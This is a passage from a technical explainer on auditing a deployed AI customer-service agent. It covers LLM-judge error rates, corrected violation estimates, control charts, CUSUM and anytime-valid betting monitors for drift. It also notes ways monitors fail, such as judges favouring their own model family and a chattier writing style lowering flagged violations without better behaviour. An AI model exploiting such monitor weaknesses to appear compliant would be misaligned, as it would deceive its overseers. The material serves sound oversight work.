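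The methods also fail in different circumstances. Prediction-powered inference requires gold labels from the same traffic. If the company reused a gold set in which half the sessions were violations, the untuned method would adjust the refund agent's 1.09% to 5.6%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.1%, because it estimates the two error rates separately, but it requires those error rates to be the same in the gold set as in live traffic.

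A company that only wants a pass or fail can use the method in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The method converts the tolerance into the rate that the judge would report for an agent exactly at the limit, which is 1.09% for the refund agent. It then sets the pass mark below that rate to allow for chance in both the judge's sample and the gold labels, so that an agent over the limit passes only about 5% of the time.

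With 50,000 judged sessions and 10,000 acceptable sessions with gold labels, an agent passes only if the judge flags less than about 0.91% of its sessions. The judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sessions, so an agent with no violations would pass only about one time in five. The method protects against false claims of compliance here, but it would also reject most compliant agents.

Feng and colleagues' test did better in their own experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, where failures were more common. When the judge was accurate, it beat a test that used only the small human-labelled set, though prediction-powered tests were usually more likely to pass a good model. All of these practical tests did worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates, a difference the researchers call the "Oracle Gap". They warn that their approximations may be less precise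 when failures are rare.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, aim for a more accurate estimate from a small gold set. They estimate the violation rate and both of the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best fit the human and judge labels. They consider only error rates within ranges computed from the gold labels, which rules out implausible answers. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Making separate estimates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

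The method can produce biased estimates because its ranges for the judge's error rates are normally 75% intervals, which will sometimes exclude the true rate. The researchers' analysis of a simpler case, with fixed error rates instead of ranges, shows that the bias from a wrong value persists however much data the company collects. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate causes 999 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The method therefore still depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the hardest number to measure precisely enough.

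### How often judges agree with people

Judges in recent studies had false-alarm rates far above the 0.07% that the refund agent would need. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a human annotator on 855 pairs of replies from agents with and without memories of earlier tasks. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, had people label 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies.

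| Study | Violations the judge caught | Acceptable items it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *ScopeBench*, second check | 36 of 36 | about 9.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
| *SARSteer* | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (13.7%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 87% | about 13% |

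The last row differs from the published error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calculates its miss rate of 9.6% by dividing 26 missed violations by all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that only about 195 of the replies were violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. Most of these misses involved subtle harm. In *SARSteer*, the judge tended to flag harmless replies because their topic sounded dangerous.

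These false-alarm rates mostly come from prompts that raise safety questions, so they are probably higher than the rate in everyday traffic. The company needs to measure the rate on its own sessions. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.07%, reviewers would have to check about 4,300 acceptable sessions and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

Some of the judges' apparent errors are also arguable. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 examples and found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. For final replies, the average kappa between judges and people was 0.74, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that a judge can do the job of an additional human reviewer on that kind of material. It is weaker evidence that judges can measure rare violations accurately,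 because the study used a balanced sample and 80 examples are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

Accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A judge that does well on violent content may therefore still miss an unauthorised promise of a refund.

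### Changes that alter a judge's error rates

A company can change its judge's verdicts by editing the policy document. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning. They then had four small judges assess the same records of agents' behaviour under the original and reworded policies. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they also ran the original prompt three times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of repeated verdicts disagreed.

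Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond random variation. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy's meaning. But if rewording a policy changed even 1% of verdicts, and most of those became flags, the added flags would far exceed a tolerance of 0.1%.

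The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent rewrites. That rating seems harsh, because three of their five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and about half the cases in the main sample were clear, so random variation alone would put roughly 30% of the changes in that category.

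*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that they mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe, even when given a custom policy. This may be compatible with the strict-to-lenient result, since a judge might respond to the difference between "must not" and "should avoid" without fully adopting an unfamiliar rule. Before relying on a judge, the company should test it on sessions where company policy differs from common sense, such as one where the agent gives a refund that seems fair but exceeds the authorised amount.

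The instructions around the policy also affect a judge's grades. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three differently prompted copies of one small judge graded about 2.46 million outputs and all agreed on 75.1% of them. Agreement was 80.2% for outputs that complied with a request but only 48.3% for those that redirected the user to something safer. The copies could not see the original request, which probably made redirections harder to grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests judges by altering the outputs they grade, also found no setup that was reliable across all its tests.

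A judge's verdict can also change with the agent's writing style. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers had a model retell the same replies as stories. This barely affected human judgements, but the miss rates of three safety judges rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. The judges were older, specialised models, so the effect may be smaller in current ones. If it persists, an agent that becomes chattier after an update could appear to break fewer rules without behaving any better.

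*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' performance also depended heavily on which model they were grading, and that many judges were close to random guessing on outputs unlike those used to validate them. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem.

Judges are often lenient towards their own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that software could verify, such as whether a reply contained commas. When a reply failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Yet 97% of its coding verdicts were correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias.

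On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In the tests with verifiable criteria, a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote a reply does little to stop a judge from favouring its own replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges seem to prefer the kind of answer they would write. The same bias may affect *ScopeBench*, which hid the models' names but used a Claude judge to grade eight models, three of which were Claude models.

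Not every judge shows this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comparisons between models stayed much the same whichever judge was used, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The refund company would be safest choosing a judge from a different family than the agent's, then measuring how often that judge misses the agent's own violations.

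All of these effects undermine the Rogan–Gladen correction, which assumes constant error rates. The company needs new gold labels whenever it changes the rubric, the agent or the judge.

### Where judges help most

Even an inaccurate judge can be good at finding violations. If reviewers read 3,000 random sessions from a month with 50 violations, they will find about three. A judge with 90% sensitivity finds 45, and people can confirm them by reading about 545 flagged sessions. The company can then repair the damage and look for a common cause.

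A judge can also detect violations that a simple script would miss. A text search for the hidden code would have found only 46 of the 331 extra runs that the *ScopeBench* judge flagged. That judge cost an average of $0.23 per run during calibration. At that price, grading the refund agent's 50,000 monthly sessions would cost about $11,500, though the actual cost would probably be lower because refund sessions are shorter.

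Judges are also useful for comparing two versions of an agent. If the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the rate measured by a judge with 99% specificity will rise from 1.09% to about 1.45%. Both measured rates are far too high, but with 50,000 sessions for each version, the increase is much larger than chance would explain. The comparison fails if the judge makes mistakes more often on one version, so people should check some of the new flags by hand.

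Finally, a judge can make an audit cheaper even if nobody estimates the judge's error rates. Suppose the refund agent's true violation rate is 0.05%, so 25 of the month's 50,000 sessions contain a violation. The judge flags 22 of them and about 500 acceptable sessions. People read all 522 and confirm the 22 violations. To show that the month's total is below 50, the company now has to show that the judge missed fewer than 28 violations.

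Reviewers can do this with 95% confidence by reading about 7,800 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and finding no more than one violation. If the judge missed three violations, the reviewers will succeed about 93% of the time. The whole audit takes about 8,400 reviews, less than half of the 18,000 or more that a purely random sample needs for a similar chance of success. If the judge is worse than expected, the audit will need more reviews or fail more often, but the risk of a false claim of compliance will still be at most 5%, provided the human reviewers are right.

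## How do control charts tell drift from ordinary variation?

A monthly audit can take weeks to reveal that an agent has changed. A control chart plots the violation rate every day, so it can show a change sooner. But the rate also goes up and down when nothing has changed.

The model causes some of the ordinary variation on a control chart. Nicholson found that, even with the randomness setting at zero, small changes to the wording of a prompt raised the share of distinct answers from 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. A chart of violations doesn't count harmless differences in how answers are worded, but it still varies by chance with which sessions are in the day's sample.

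### A chart for a violation rate

Suppose the refund company grades 500 random replies a day for a minor fault, such as declining a refund without giving a reason. Over several months, 2% of replies have had this fault, or about ten a day. If each reply has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/500) = 0.626%.

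The upper control limit is three standard deviations above the average, at 2% + 1.88% = 3.88%. That is 19.4 replies, so the chart signals when graders find 20 or more violations. The lower limit is 0.12%, so only a day with no violations falls below it. At a steady 2%, such a day would occur about once in 24,000 days, so the lower limit is almost useless for detecting an improvement.

The binomial formula from the sampling audit gives the chance of an alarm on any given day. If the true violation rate stays at 2%, graders find 20 or more violations on 0.31% of days, so the chart gives a false alarm once every 320 days on average. The normal approximation underestimates how often this happens, giving one every 740 days, because violation counts have a longer upper tail. If the true rate rises to 3%, the daily chance of an alarm is 12.1%. The company would then wait about eight days on average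 for an alarm, with a 16% chance of waiting more than two weeks.

Grading more replies makes drift much easier to detect. With 2,000 graded a day, the upper limit falls to 2.94%, and if the underlying rate rises to 3%, the daily rate exceeds that limit on more than half of days.

These figures apply only if the underlying rate is steady, which it seldom is in real traffic. Mondays may bring more complaints, and a sale may bring more first-time customers. If the underlying rate varied from day to day with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the 500-reply chart would give a false alarm about every two months. The company should compare the variation it has seen with what the formula predicts, and widen the limits if the observed variation is larger.

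A short baseline causes a similar problem. Ten days of grading gives 5,000 replies, and an estimate from that many can easily be 0.2 percentage points too low. If the company estimated 1.8% instead of 2%, the chart would signal at 18 violations and give a false alarm every 75 days on average. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that short calibration made its drift monitor miss its false-alarm target. Even long calibration can be inaccurate. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), one monitor was calibrated on 400 streams to average 200,000 rounds between false alarms, but it averaged only about 154,000 on new streams.

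### Catching a small rise sooner

The basic chart tests each day separately, so it misses patterns across days. Three days at 3.4% are more suspicious than one, even if none of them crosses the limit. Run rules detect such patterns. A common one signals when two of three consecutive points are more than two standard deviations above the average, which here means 17 or more violations in a day. Adding this rule cuts the average time to detect a rise to 3% from about eight days to six, but false alarms occur every 240 days instead of every 320.

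Each additional rule also produces more false alarms. With normally distributed data, using all four classic Western Electric rules reduces the average time between false alarms from 370 points to about 92. A company that keeps adding rules until the chart catches everything will soon have so many false alarms that people ignore the chart.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one day to the next. If x is the day's number of violations, μ₀ the usual number and k an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

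Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k).

The chart signals when S reaches a threshold h. For the refund company, μ₀ is 10, and k = 2 and h = 12 work well. If graders find 15, 14, 16 and 15 violations on four consecutive days, S goes from 3 to 5 to 9 to 12, and the chart signals on the fourth day. None of those days comes near the three-sigma limit of 20. A good day lowers S, but never below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset a later rise.

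| Chart for 500 replies a day | Days between chart false alarms | Days to catch a rise to 2.5% | Days to catch a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma upper limit | 320 | 35 | 8 |
| The same, with the two-of-three rule | 240 | 23 | 6 |
| CUSUM with k = 2 and h = 12 | 370 | 14 | 4 |

These figures are averages and include only signals of a rise. The CUSUM does better in every column. Its advantage is largest for small, lasting increases, but the three-sigma limit is still useful for catching a sudden spike on a single day.

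For normally distributed data, Siegmund's approximation gives the average wait without a simulation. Let Δ be the amount by which S tends to rise each day and b be h + 1.166, both measured in standard deviations of the daily figure. The average wait is then about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²).

The common settings are k at half a standard deviation and h at four. When nothing has changed, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 338 days between false alarms. If the average rises by one standard deviation, Δ becomes +0.5 and the alarm comes after about eight days, compared with 44 for a three-sigma limit.

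Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the same advantage when they simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT images a day (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*). After a month, they raised the share of images of the wrong kind from 0–1% to 3–5%. A CUSUM of the daily average signalled within two days. A three-sigma chart signalled once, a week after the change, and then returned to normal, so staff might have dismissed the signal as a fluke.

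The CUSUM did less well when children's chest X-rays entered a stream of adult ones. It caught the change quickly but also gave several false alarms beforehand, and Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that some older children's images look much like adults'. All of these tests monitored a model's input images, and a rise in unusual inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers have become worse.

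In another FDA project, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) apply the CUSUM to the performance of medical AI models in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. AIM-CU, a related FDA tool that Prathapan presented, starts from the false-alarm rate a hospital can accept, then calculates the settings and the likely delay in detecting a change of a given size. Starting from the false-alarm rate is sensible because a company can decide how many false alarms its staff have time to investigate, whereas few people would know what value of h to choose.

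*KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for unfairness between patient groups, shows why no single threshold suits every cohort. Across 48 runs with an artificial drift, none of three CUSUM thresholds caught every change. Nearly all the misses came from some cohorts, and nearly all the false alarms came from others.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart works about as well as a CUSUM and is easier to explain. It plots

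zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

where x is now the day's rate. With λ = 0.2, today's rate gets a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The average fluctuates only a third as much as the daily rate, because its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √(λ/(2 − λ)). The upper limit is therefore 2.63% instead of 3.88%. If the true rate jumps to 3%, the average will typically pass that limit on the fifth day.

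### When violations are rare

These methods don't work well for the refund agent's tolerance of 0.1%. At that rate, a daily sample of 500 sessions contains an average of one violation every two days. The three-sigma formula gives a negative lower limit and an upper limit of 0.52%, so three or more violations in a day would trigger a signal. Chance alone would produce that many about once every 70 days.

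When violations are rare, the number of sessions between them is a better thing to chart. At a rate of 0.1%, the average gap is 1,000 sessions. One short gap is weak evidence of drift, because the next violation will come within ten sessions about 1% of the time even if the rate hasn't changed. The company can instead count the sessions until the fifth violation, which should be about 5,000, and then restart the count.

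If an agent normally commits violations in 0.1% of sessions and the chart signals whenever five violations arrive within 1,280 sessions, each group of five has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. At 50,000 sessions a month, that is one false alarm every ten months on average. If the violation rate rises to 0.5%, the chart will usually signal within a day. If it rises to 0.2%, the chart will take about two weeks to signal.

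This method requires the company to check every session, because a small sample would contain too few violations to measure the time between them. It suits refund calls, which a script already checks, but not raw flags from a language model judge, because the chart would mainly track the judge's errors.

### More charts, more false alarms

A company rarely watches just one number. It may chart violations, refusals, refund sizes and complaints, each for several languages and types of customer. With 20 charts like the first one, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

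1 − (1 − 0.0031)²⁰ = 6%,

or one every 16 days. With 100 charts it is 27%, about two a week. This assumes that the charts move independently. If they move together, false alarms come in clusters on fewer days.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among the charts. To keep the whole set of 20 to less than one false alarm a year, the company would have to raise the threshold on each chart from 20 violations to 24. But a rise to 3% on one chart would then take an average of 56 days to detect, instead of eight. It is usually better to chart a few important behaviours and keep the other figures for diagnosis. Anytime-valid tests can also control false alarms when people keep checking the results.

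Software for monitoring machine learning often makes this problem worse, because it tests many features of the incoming data with default thresholds. Singh (2026), in the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five such detectors on census records. Each simulated day used a random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false. The table shows how many days out of 30 had an alarm, on average, for three of the five detectors.

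| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Classifier that tries to tell new data from old | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The population stability index, which banks use widely in credit scoring, sorts the data into bins. If a bin holds a share e of the reference data and a share a of today's, the index is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all the bins. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

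That threshold is the same for every batch size, whereas control limits widen as the sample shrinks. With ten bins, a large reference set and no change, the index averages about 9/n, where n is the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just under the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. The calculation doesn't fully explain the 29 days of alarms at 100 records. The data had 14 features, and small batches may have missed their rarer categories, which would inflate the index.

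A detector with few false alarms can still miss real shifts. Singh also shifted people's ages in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected this on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, had almost no false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts.

Singh's detailed results list the same numbers of false alarms with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the experiment doesn't support Singh's conclusion that the correction substantially reduced them. The experiment also didn't involve text or agents. For the refund company, detectors like these can't show that violations have risen, but they could help explain a rise, for instance by showing that more customers are writing in Spanish.

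### MarginLab's daily test

MarginLab, an independent company, runs a public tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It built the tracker after Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that bugs had degraded its models' answers. Every day, the agent attempts 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems with automatic tests. The tracker measures pass rates rather than violation rates, but the statistics are the same.

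If the true pass rate is 58%, the rate measured over 50 attempts has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A day's result must therefore differ from the baseline by about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the threshold for significance in a later version of the tracker was 13.8 points for 50 attempts, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400.

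In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant fall over the past month, from 58% to 54%, based on 655 runs. If the 58% baseline is exact, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. But the baseline was also an estimate. If it too came from 655 runs, the margin of error on the difference would be ±5.4 points, and chance would produce such a gap about 14% of the time. Reliably detecting a real fall of four points would take roughly 2,400 runs in each period.

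A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the team had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The fault can hardly explain the whole fall. Two days of tests are only 100 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by about 26 points to account for it, and the daily chart should have shown a drop that large.

The evidence is a little stronger than this because the tracker repeats a fixed set of tasks. Those that Claude Code always passes or always fails add no random variation, so the ordinary formula overstates the noise. However, the 50 tasks may not represent other coding work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that an automated audit flagged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken. MarginLab chose its tasks selectively, so it may have avoided many of these. A task that always fails wouldn't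 cause a false alarm, but it would make the tracker less sensitive.

The tracker also tests its daily, weekly and monthly figures repeatedly, which makes a "significant" result more likely to appear by chance. The January figures were a good reason to run more tests but weak evidence that Claude Code had become worse. In a Hacker News discussion of the tracker, a co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. Five runs would reduce the daily margin of error to about 2.5 points but cost 30 times as much.

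AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) takes the cumulative approach instead, using the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM. As of 13 November 2026, after 50 to 52 days of results, the test had detected no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5's coding, reasoning or use of tools.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A chart can compare today's behaviour with a fixed past period or with a window that moves forward each day. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method can measure how far the distribution of a model's responses has moved from either the previous period or the original baseline.

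In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that shared information. The agents answered 50 questions. The answers to ten of these changed over time, and the agents learned the new answers from each other. Helm and colleagues charted a single number that summarised the whole group's responses.

When its limits were fixed after an initial period, the chart gave repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. It stayed mostly quiet when the limits were based on the latest 200 rounds. But a moving baseline can also hide slow deterioration. Each small decline becomes part of the baseline, so behaviour can become much worse without any single point looking unusual.

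Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every harmful change. That seems plausible for a chart like theirs, which measures whether responses have changed but not whether they are acceptable. Charting violations of a written policy separates legitimate learning from harmful change better. An agent that learns the new delivery times should not give more unauthorised refunds as a result, so a company can keep a fixed baseline for violations without flagging that learning. Because the tolerance is also fixed, a slow rise in violations will eventually cross it. This still depends on the grader recognising the violations, which may be hard if the agent's behaviour changes in ways the policy's writers didn't anticipate.

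Systems that adapt can also hide a change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studies classifiers that retrain themselves as data arrives. A lasting change in the data causes only a short burst of errors before the classifier adjusts, and a CUSUM may not accumulate enough evidence in that time. An agent that learns from corrections could similarly make a mistake for two days and then stop. The refund company would still want to find the customers affected.

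### When to reset the baseline

The company should reset the baseline after a deliberate change that it has tested and accepted, such as a new model version. It then needs new data to set new limits, because limits don't transfer reliably between models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

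A more basic problem in the same study was that the decline in ordinary dialogues began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. A new agent that behaves badly from launch presents the same problem, so the company should check the agent's first month against the tolerance before using it as a baseline.

An improvement is also a reason to reset the limits. If a better prompt cuts the refund company's minor faults from 2% to 1%, the rate could double again unnoticed under the old limit of 3.88%. New limits based on 1% would signal at 12 violations, and a return to 2% would reach that number on about three days in ten.

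A change in traffic may raise the violation rate even if the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. This could happen if the company starts serving business customers, whose requests are harder. If the new group's rate is acceptable, the company can give the group its own chart and baseline. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* automates a similar test. Its original monitor kept checking almost every item after a harmless shift in the data. A modified version accepted the new data as normal only once there was enough evidence that the risk was below the limit. It eventually checked fewer than 1% of items, and in the cases tested it caught harmful shifts as quickly as the original.

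An unexplained alarm is a bad reason to reset the baseline. If the rate has risen to 3% and nobody knows why, a new baseline of 3% will stop the alarms without fixing the fault. The company should first regrade some old replies with the current judge to see whether the agent or the grading has changed. It should also keep the original baseline on the chart after every reset, so that a series of small, individually reasonable resets remains visible.

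## How can a live system be tested repeatedly without piling up false alarms?

Each test of a live agent adds another chance of a false alarm. If each daily test has a 5% chance of one and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest day's, lowers this chance because the tests overlap, but it is still more than a quarter after 30 days and keeps rising with more testing.

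An ordinary control chart only limits how often false alarms occur on average. That is enough if an engineer just reads the logs after an alarm, but a company may want stronger protection if an alarm takes the agent offline. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often or how long the company checks the data.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for an open-source statistics library, compares two ways of monitoring a simulated chatbot. The chatbot made things up in 28% of conversations every week for 50 weeks, below the limit of 30%. Computing a fresh confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. An anytime-valid monitor gave none on the same data.

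### A bet against the agent

The simplest anytime-valid test works like a series of bets that the agent is over its limit. The company opens an imaginary account with €1 and bets part of the balance on each reply. The balance rises after a violation and falls slightly after an acceptable reply. The company sets the odds so that the balance should not grow on average while the agent stays within its limit.

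Suppose the refund company accepts the minor fault from the last section in at most 2% of replies and wants to catch a rise to 3%. It multiplies the balance by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, after each violation and by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, after each acceptable reply. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1.

If the true rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. (This is the likelihood ratio from sequential sampling, without the boundary for accepting a batch.)

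Statisticians call such a balance a supermartingale. If Wₜ is the balance after t replies, the condition is

E[Wₜ | everything seen before reply t] ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that an account starting at €1 and never going below zero will ever reach €1/δ by luck alone is at most δ. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the company raises an alarm when the account reaches €20.

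To see why, imagine 1,000 companies whose agents are all within tolerance. Each opens an account with €1 and closes it if the balance reaches €20. No account should grow on average, so together the accounts should hold no more than €1,000 on average. That is enough for only 50 accounts, or 5%, to reach €20.

Here is a short run with 500 graded replies a day.

| Day | Violations | Day's multiplier | Balance |
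|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.57 | €0.57 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.00 | €1.15 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.59 | €5.26 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.03 | €15.92 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.32 | €20.98 |

The alarm comes on day 5, although no single day reached the 20 violations that would have set off the three-sigma chart.

The company can change its stakes as it learns more, but it must set each stake before seeing the next reply. If it doesn't know how large a rise to expect, it can split the €1 among several accounts that bet on rises of different sizes and add up their balances. GLIDE's *Monitors* does this with a continuous range of stakes.

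Dividing the money also works for several behaviours. With 20 behaviours, each account starts with five cents and has to grow 400-fold to reach €20. If the rate rises to 3% just as the accounts open, detection takes about six days on average instead of three or four, compared with 56 days for the corrected three-sigma chart.

### Many judge scores and a few gold labels

Someone still has to grade the replies. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct a judge's rate, normally gives a single estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend it to a continuing stream with a six-step method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

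1. Before launch, the company estimates the agent's usual violation rate, takes an upper confidence bound on it and adds the largest increase it will accept. The result is the alarm limit. GLIDE's version uses a fixed tolerance instead.
2. At each time step after launch, the judge scores many outputs and people label a few others. The judge also scores the ones that people label.
3. The company estimates that step's rate as H + η(J − K). H is the human violation rate on the labelled outputs, K is the judge's rate on those same outputs, and J is its rate on the unlabelled ones. The weight η, which the company sets from earlier data, determines how much the judge's scores count.
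4. It averages the estimates from every step so far to get the running violation rate.
5. It subtracts a margin, calculated from a betting account like the one above, to get a lower bound. With the chosen probability, this bound never exceeds the true running rate at any step.
6. It raises an alarm when the lower bound passes the limit.

The judge's bias cancels out on average in step 3, so a poor judge delays the alarm but doesn't raise the probability of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

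Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered benchmark questions. At each step, the method received one question with a known answer and 15 labelled by another model. From step 200, they introduced harder questions. The true running error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500. With the known answers alone, it came at around step 530, so adding the other model's labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

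Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model. In runs without a harmful change, the share that had raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step. But 15% is a loose target, and a stricter one would delay alarms further.

As with a single estimate, a judge with 99% specificity barely helps when violations are rare. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for how long a test takes to raise an alarm when an agent is over its limit from the start. Suppose the refund agent's true violation rate is 0.5%, its limit is 0.1%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the most favourable settings, the formula gives a delay of about 2,800 human labels without a judge. Adding 15 scores per label from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises the delay to about 7,100 labels if the judge's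 scores get full weight, and reduces it to about 2,700 at the best weight.

A betting account designed for yes-or-no labels would need only about 900, because it can multiply its balance by five after each violation. Zhang and colleagues' margin has to work for any score between two fixed limits, so it can't bet as much on a rare event.

### How much delay the guarantee costs

A running average responds slowly after a long good period. In a second simulation, GLIDE made the chatbot's error rate start climbing after week 15. The weekly rate passed the 30% limit in week 18, but the alarm did not come until week 38, when the true weekly rate was about 55%. The alarm came this late even with a generous 30% limit on the chance of a false alarm, although the monitor had only 20 human labels a week.

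Part of the delay in detecting drift comes from the anytime-valid monitors' caution. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* simulated 250 streams without drift and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The false-alarm rate for fresh intervals exceeded 20% before the end of the 100 batches, while the rate for the anytime-valid monitors stayed near zero. Since that is far below the limit, a less cautious method could have detected real drift sooner.

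The betting account has the same weakness. If the refund agent stays at exactly 2% for a month, the balance will typically fall below a trillionth of a euro. If the rate then rose to 3%, the balance would take about another month to reach €20. Staking less during quiet periods or opening a new account every month would reduce this loss. With 12 accounts a year, an alarm threshold of €240 for each account keeps the year's total risk of a false alarm to 5%.

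| Method, with 500 replies a day | Chance of a false alarm in a year at 2% | Days to catch a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with k = 2 and h = 12 | about 63% | 4 |
| One account, alarm at €20 | at most 5% | 3 to 4 if the rise comes at the start, about 30 after a month at 2% |
| New account each month, alarm at €240 | at most 5% | 6 to 23, depending on when in the month the rise comes |

A CUSUM behaves like a betting account that the company tops up to €1 whenever the balance falls below it. The top-ups keep the chart ready to react, but they also make a false alarm certain eventually. The refund company could run a CUSUM and a betting account without top-ups on the same data. An alarm from the CUSUM would start an investigation, and one from the betting account would justify a disruptive response such as taking the agent offline.

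### Whether the agent or the judge has changed

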